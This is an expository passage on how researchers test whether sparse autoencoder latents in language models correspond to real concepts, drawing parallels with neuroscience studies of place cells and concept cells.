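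Templeton and colleagues tested the selectivity of a few latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each latent matched its description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well, and weak ones less so. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. A latent for errors in code responded to a misspelled variable in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English.

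They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, which is how reliably a latent responds to texts that fit its description. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate Bridge latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It was the most active latent every time.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to measure sensitivity for thousands of latents. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets of text that activated it, gave them to GPT-4.1-mini, and had it write ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a description of the latent, because a poor description could make a good latent look insensitive.

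Researchers sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B and could test 2,061 of them. An automatic test gave 1,347 of the latents an interpretability score of at least 0.9 out of 1, but 82 of these responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth.

With only ten texts per latent, some low scores are due to chance. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 of them would still score 50% or less. But almost none would score 20% or less, so chance can't explain the 23 that did. Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini doesn't seem to explain them either. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent.

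These results cover only a fifth of the sample. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare to provide 15 snippets or that often stopped responding when the text was shortened. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler latents. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, as we would expect if specific latents absorb cases from general ones.

The new texts resemble ones that already activate the latent, so this method can't reveal a category of instances that the latent always misses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* One latent for Gemma 2 9B seemed to detect the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, with a 0.99 chance of ranking a text with the phrase above a text without it. When the researchers translated the texts into French, that chance fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.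 They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent responded most to the English version and not at all to the French one.

The bridge latent keeps its meaning across languages, but the "living room" latent doesn't. The two would look equally good if judged only on a list of English examples. Concept cells differ in a similar way, since only some respond to a person's name as well as to pictures.

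### Controlling false discoveries

Anyone who searches through hundreds of neurons will find some that seem to follow almost any variable, so neuroscientists shuffle their data to see what chance alone would produce. Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) did this in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* to test whether unusually many place cells marked the location of a reward. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when an animal is in a particular place. The researchers shifted each cell's activity to a random position along the track and counted how many peaks landed in the reward zone.

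A dictionary can have tens of thousands of latents, which makes chance matches even more likely. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) controlled for chance matches with a statistical method that uses knockoffs, which are fake copies of the latents. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the real latents, but they contain no additional information about the labels the researcher wants to predict.

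Enkhbayar trained one classifier on the real latents and the knockoffs together, then subtracted the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of the real latent's weight. Call the difference W. A useless latent is as likely to have a negative W as a positive one. The number of latents with W below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many useless latents have W above t. To keep false discoveries to about 10%, the method uses the smallest t for which

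(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents in a dictionary of 32,768 for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The threshold for W came out at 0.158, and 129 latents (25.2%) passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower.

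Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% represent noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. A latent can represent dates perfectly well without helping to predict whether a critic liked a film. The method also tests whether a latent adds information beyond what the other latents provide, so it can miss both of two latents that carry the same signal. The 10% limit is only approximate here because Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas most latents are exactly zero most of the time.

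Enkhbayar also suggests that latents with strongly negative values capture misleading patterns. But the method relies on useless latents producing negative values by chance, so these values need no special explanation.

Passing the test shows that a latent is associated with sentiment, but not that the language model uses it. A latent that responded only to the word "awful" could easily pass, even if the model had never learned what the word means.

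### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models that had random weights and so had learned nothing about language. In one version, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

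For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues scored how well a language model's descriptions of 100 latents predicted which words activated them. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a stable representation. The scores then fell to about chance.

A latent may be easy to describe because of structure in the text rather than anything the network learned. Text is already sparse, because any particular word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input is a sparse sum, x = Dz. Multiplying it by a table of random weights, W, gives Wx = (WD)z. This is still a sparse sum with the same coefficients z, with WD in place of D, so an autoencoder can find the parts even though the weights are random. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but Heap and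 colleagues found in small simulations that random networks with such steps can preserve this sparse structure and perhaps strengthen it. The fly's mushroom body similarly preserves relations between odours, even though its wiring is largely random.

In trained networks, latents from deeper layers responded to a wider range of words, while in random networks most latents in every layer responded to one word or a few. The average description score did not reflect this difference, since a latent that responds to a single word is very easy to describe.

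Some earlier comparisons found a clear difference between trained and random networks. In Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model, description scores were higher for the trained network than for random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks.

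Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its sparse parts, such as rare words, already have meanings. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If it isn't, a random network would have no sparse, already meaningful part of the input to pass on to the autoencoder.

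### Random dictionaries for trained networks

Another kind of baseline keeps the trained language model but randomizes part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, they froze the atoms at random values and trained the encoder. In another, they froze the encoder's weights at random values and trained the atoms and thresholds. In a third, they trained the atoms but kept each atom's cosine similarity to its random starting value at 0.8 or higher.

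With completely random atoms, the best single latent detected concepts such as sentiment with 70% accuracy on average, the same as in an ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Descriptions of latents with nearly frozen atoms were also about as accurate as usual, at 88% compared with 90%.

However, the nearly frozen atoms can still learn a lot. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so a random atom is almost at right angles to any particular feature. Adding 0.8 times the original atom to 0.6 times the feature gives a new atom that is within the limit but has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The fully frozen versions are a stricter baseline, and they did worse on some tests. They explained about 60% of the variation in the model's activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder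 and 79% for the one with nearly frozen atoms. When the encoder was random, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions more than 70% accurate.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of the tests rather than a rejection of sparse autoencoders. But they also found that autoencoders can miss most of the true features in artificial data. They generated data from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, every type explained about 71% of the variation but found mostly the common features. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

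TopK activates the same number of latents for every input. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents, recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other autoencoders failed because of how they learned. Measuring reconstruction alone would not have revealed this failure, because BatchTopK still explained about two-thirds of the variation.

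### Counterparts in other networks and in brains

If a unit stands for something real, similar units should appear in other systems that learn about the same things. Edge-selective neurons recur across monkeys, but Kenyon cells differ from fly to fly, and many latents disappear when an autoencoder is retrained with only its random starting weights changed.

Zhou and Klindt tested a more specific prediction, that units which are easier to interpret have closer counterparts in other networks. They studied the networks' own neurons rather than latents. They scored each neuron's interpretability automatically, then correlated its activity with that of every neuron in another network and kept the strongest correlation.

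In four vision models trained on the same images, the more interpretable neurons had closer counterparts in the other models. This held for all 12 comparisons, counting each pair of models in both directions. The relation also held, though more weakly, among three small language models, which Zhou and Klindt compared on the 100,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia.

They also used recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images. The correlation between interpretability and having a close counterpart was not statistically significant in either monkey (0.158 for the 110 neurons in one, p = 0.10, and 0.135 for the 58 neurons in the other, p = 0.31).

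The monkey data are too limited to settle the question. If the true correlation were 0.15, an experiment would need about 350 neurons for an 80% chance of detecting it. The few dozen neurons recorded in the other monkey also probably did not include a given neuron's closest counterpart. Even a reliable correlation of 0.15 would be weak, because interpretability would account for only about 2% of the variation in how well neurons match. Noise could also produce some of that correlation, because a noisy neuron is harder to interpret and less correlated with any other neuron.

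Several works from 2026 compare latents with the human brain, mostly using fMRI. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) used a language model's latents to predict brain responses. The predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.285, versus 0.251 for principal components of the model's activity. Features based on answers to about 100 questions reached 0.278, which was not significantly different from the result for latents. Some groups of latents also matched regions that earlier studies had linked to the same kind of meaning. For example, latents for emotion matched the front of the temporal lobe.

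For vision models, *SAEs-BrainMap* reports a robust match between latents and regions of the ventral visual pathway, which runs from V1 to the temporal lobe. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) is less favourable. It examined the five latents of a vision model that best predicted each of several brain regions. For an area that responds to places, these latents mostly responded to outdoor scenes, which is a reasonable match, but overall the latents gave only a rough picture of what the regions respond to. The paper's own competing method, which describes images with typical examples called prototypes, produced more coherent groups and better predictions.

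*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) selected between 184 and 190 brain-aligned latents in each of three models that process text, images and sound. To control for chance, it compared how well these latents match across models with how well 30 randomly chosen sets of the same size match.

Good predictions of brain activity don't show that the latents are the right units. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* links latents to the brain with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Like many methods for comparing brains and networks, ridge regression can't distinguish aligned units from rotated ones, because once the latents are on a common scale, rotating them into mixtures of one another doesn't change the predictions. fMRI also can't show whether any one neuron corresponds to a latent.

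### Stimulating place cells

To find out whether place cells guide behaviour, Robinson and colleagues trained mice to run along a two-metre virtual track, stop in a reward zone and lick for sugar water. They recorded about 600 hippocampal neurons per session and identified place cells for the reward zone. Then, whenever a mouse crossed a point in the middle of the track, they used light to stimulate some of these cells, of which only about 15 responded on average.

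The mice licked more at that point, as they normally did in the reward zone. Activating place cells for the start of the track did not increase licking, but the mice ran past the reward zone more often than when the researchers activated reward-zone cells. Activating a larger number of neurons that were not place cells had no detectable effect on licking. The mice's behaviour depended on which places the activated cells stood for, so extra activity in the hippocampus is not enough to explain the result.

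The stimulation was also fairly realistic. On average, it produced less activity in a neuron than occurred when the mouse ran through that neuron's preferred place.

Even this experiment can't show that the rest of the brain directly uses the activity of those 15 cells. Stimulating place cells suppressed other place cells, and many cells changed their preferred location afterwards, including ones the researchers hadn't targeted. The result also concerns a group of cells, so it doesn't show what any single cell contributes.

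### Steering a language model

Steering is the equivalent experiment with latents. Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which means they held it at a fixed value while the model processed text. They chose this value relative to the latent's normal maximum.

| Latent | Clamped value | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 times the maximum | Began to identify itself as the bridge |
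| Transit infrastructure | 5 times the maximum | Mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not have |
| Errors in code | 3 times the maximum | Reported an error in correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 times the maximum | Ignored a bug and gave the output that correct code would produce |
| Addition | 5 times the maximum | Said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3 |

Templeton and colleagues consider such effects compelling evidence that their interpretations match how the model uses the latents. The effects do provide some evidence beyond the response test, because the researchers interpreted the bridge latent from texts that activate it, then correctly predicted the effect of turning it on in a text that doesn't.

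However, clamping a latent only adds a multiple of its atom to Claude's activity, and any atom that partly overlaps with a direction the model uses can have an effect. Suppose Claude represents bridges along a direction v, and a latent's atom has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with v. Clamping the latent to ten times its maximum moves the activity along v by 10 × 0.2 = 2 times that maximum. This could easily make Claude talk about bridges, even though the atom points mostly in other directions.

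Such large values also take the model outside its normal range, whereas Robinson and colleagues stayed below the natural activity of place cells. Negative values are even less natural, because this autoencoder's latents can't fall below zero. Clamping the error latent to −5 times its maximum therefore removes the signal for an error and also pushes the model in the opposite direction.

Steering also tests only the atom, because clamping a latent overrides the encoder, which normally determines when the latent is active. Two latents with the same atom would have the same steering effect even if one responded to every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge and the other to one mention in ten.

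Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an imperfect dictionary can change a model's behaviour. They tried to alter one fact about a subject and leave the others alone, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. They trained a procedure to choose which latents to replace, then swapped the values of those latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". A score of 1 would mean that every edit worked and nothing else changed. An ordinary autoencoder scored about 0.73, and one with completely random atoms scored about 0.6. The version with nearly frozen atoms did at least as well as the ordinary one.

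Random atoms scored lower, which suggests that learned atoms help. But an edit can succeed without the right units, because many poorly chosen atoms can together produce the required change in activity.

A more convincing test would remove a latent's natural contribution while the model processes texts that activate it, then check whether the model loses the specific ability it should lose if the latent represents the concept. Removing other latents of similar strength would serve as a control, as stimulating other neurons did in mice. Chanin and colleagues came close to this test when they switched off the latent for "short" and the model's preference for the letter S fell. Templeton and colleagues also have some evidence that does not depend on clamping. When Claude worked out the result of code containing an addition, the addition latent was among the ten latents with the largest estimated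 influence on its answer.

### Latents compared with simple probes

A probe is the language-model equivalent of a neuroscientist's decoder: a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a known concept in the model's activity. If a dictionary already has a latent for the concept, choosing that latent should be easier than learning a new direction, especially when there are few examples.

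Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They trained probes on up to 128 of the latents that differed most between the two answers. For most comparisons, they used validation data to pick the best of five ordinary methods for each task, then picked again with the latent probes included. They scored both picks on new test data, and the difference shows what latents would add for someone who can already use ordinary probes.

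With plenty of examples, this procedure picked a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Latents also didn't improve average performance when there were few examples or when one answer was much more common than the other. In direct comparisons with a standard classifier, they didn't help when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, as with "living room" in French.

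Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for latents. Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result with an unequal comparison, in which latent probes could use every word in a text and ordinary probes could use only the last. Latent probes won on 19.6% of tasks under those conditions, but the figure fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could also use every word.

This doesn't prove that the latents fail to match real concepts. An autoencoder computes its latents from the model's activity, so they can't contain more information than that activity. With enough examples, an ordinary probe on the activity could do as well as one that uses a perfect dictionary. The results with few examples are more worrying, because that is where a ready-made unit for the concept should help most. But choosing among tens of thousands of latents with only a few examples also makes chance matches likely,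 so even a good dictionary might not do better.

### Searching for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such comparisons test sparse autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. Someone who trains a probe or steers a model must already know which concept to look for. They think sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody specified in advance.

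When the concept is already known, other methods often work better than latents. In work by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues on 500 concepts, four simple methods, including asking a language model directly, detected concepts better than latents did. Prompting and further training also steered a model better than clamping latents to fixed values did.

Researchers may not know in advance which concepts matter, for example when they want to find which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. A dictionary provides a long list of candidates, such as protests, economic inequality or cats, and they can look for the latents that best predict clicks. A probe can't provide such a list, because someone has to choose its concept first.

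Kantamneni and colleagues found two small examples of this. One latent was good at distinguishing ChatGPT's text from people's, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often. Another latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and its output conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels.

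In both cases, the researchers could also find the problem by examining what activated an ordinary probe, so the latents weren't essential. On the mislabelled sentences, though, the single grammar latent was considerably more accurate than the probe. The probe had learned from the faulty labels, while the autoencoder had learned its latents without any labels.

A latent can suggest a hypothesis about headlines without being a unit that the language model uses. Researchers can check the hypothesis on new headlines, and it would be just as useful if the latent came from a random network. Peng and colleagues also recommend using latents to find out which concepts a model represents when it adds numbers or has just written the first line of a poem. New texts alone can't confirm that kind of hypothesis, because the latent must also pass the use test.
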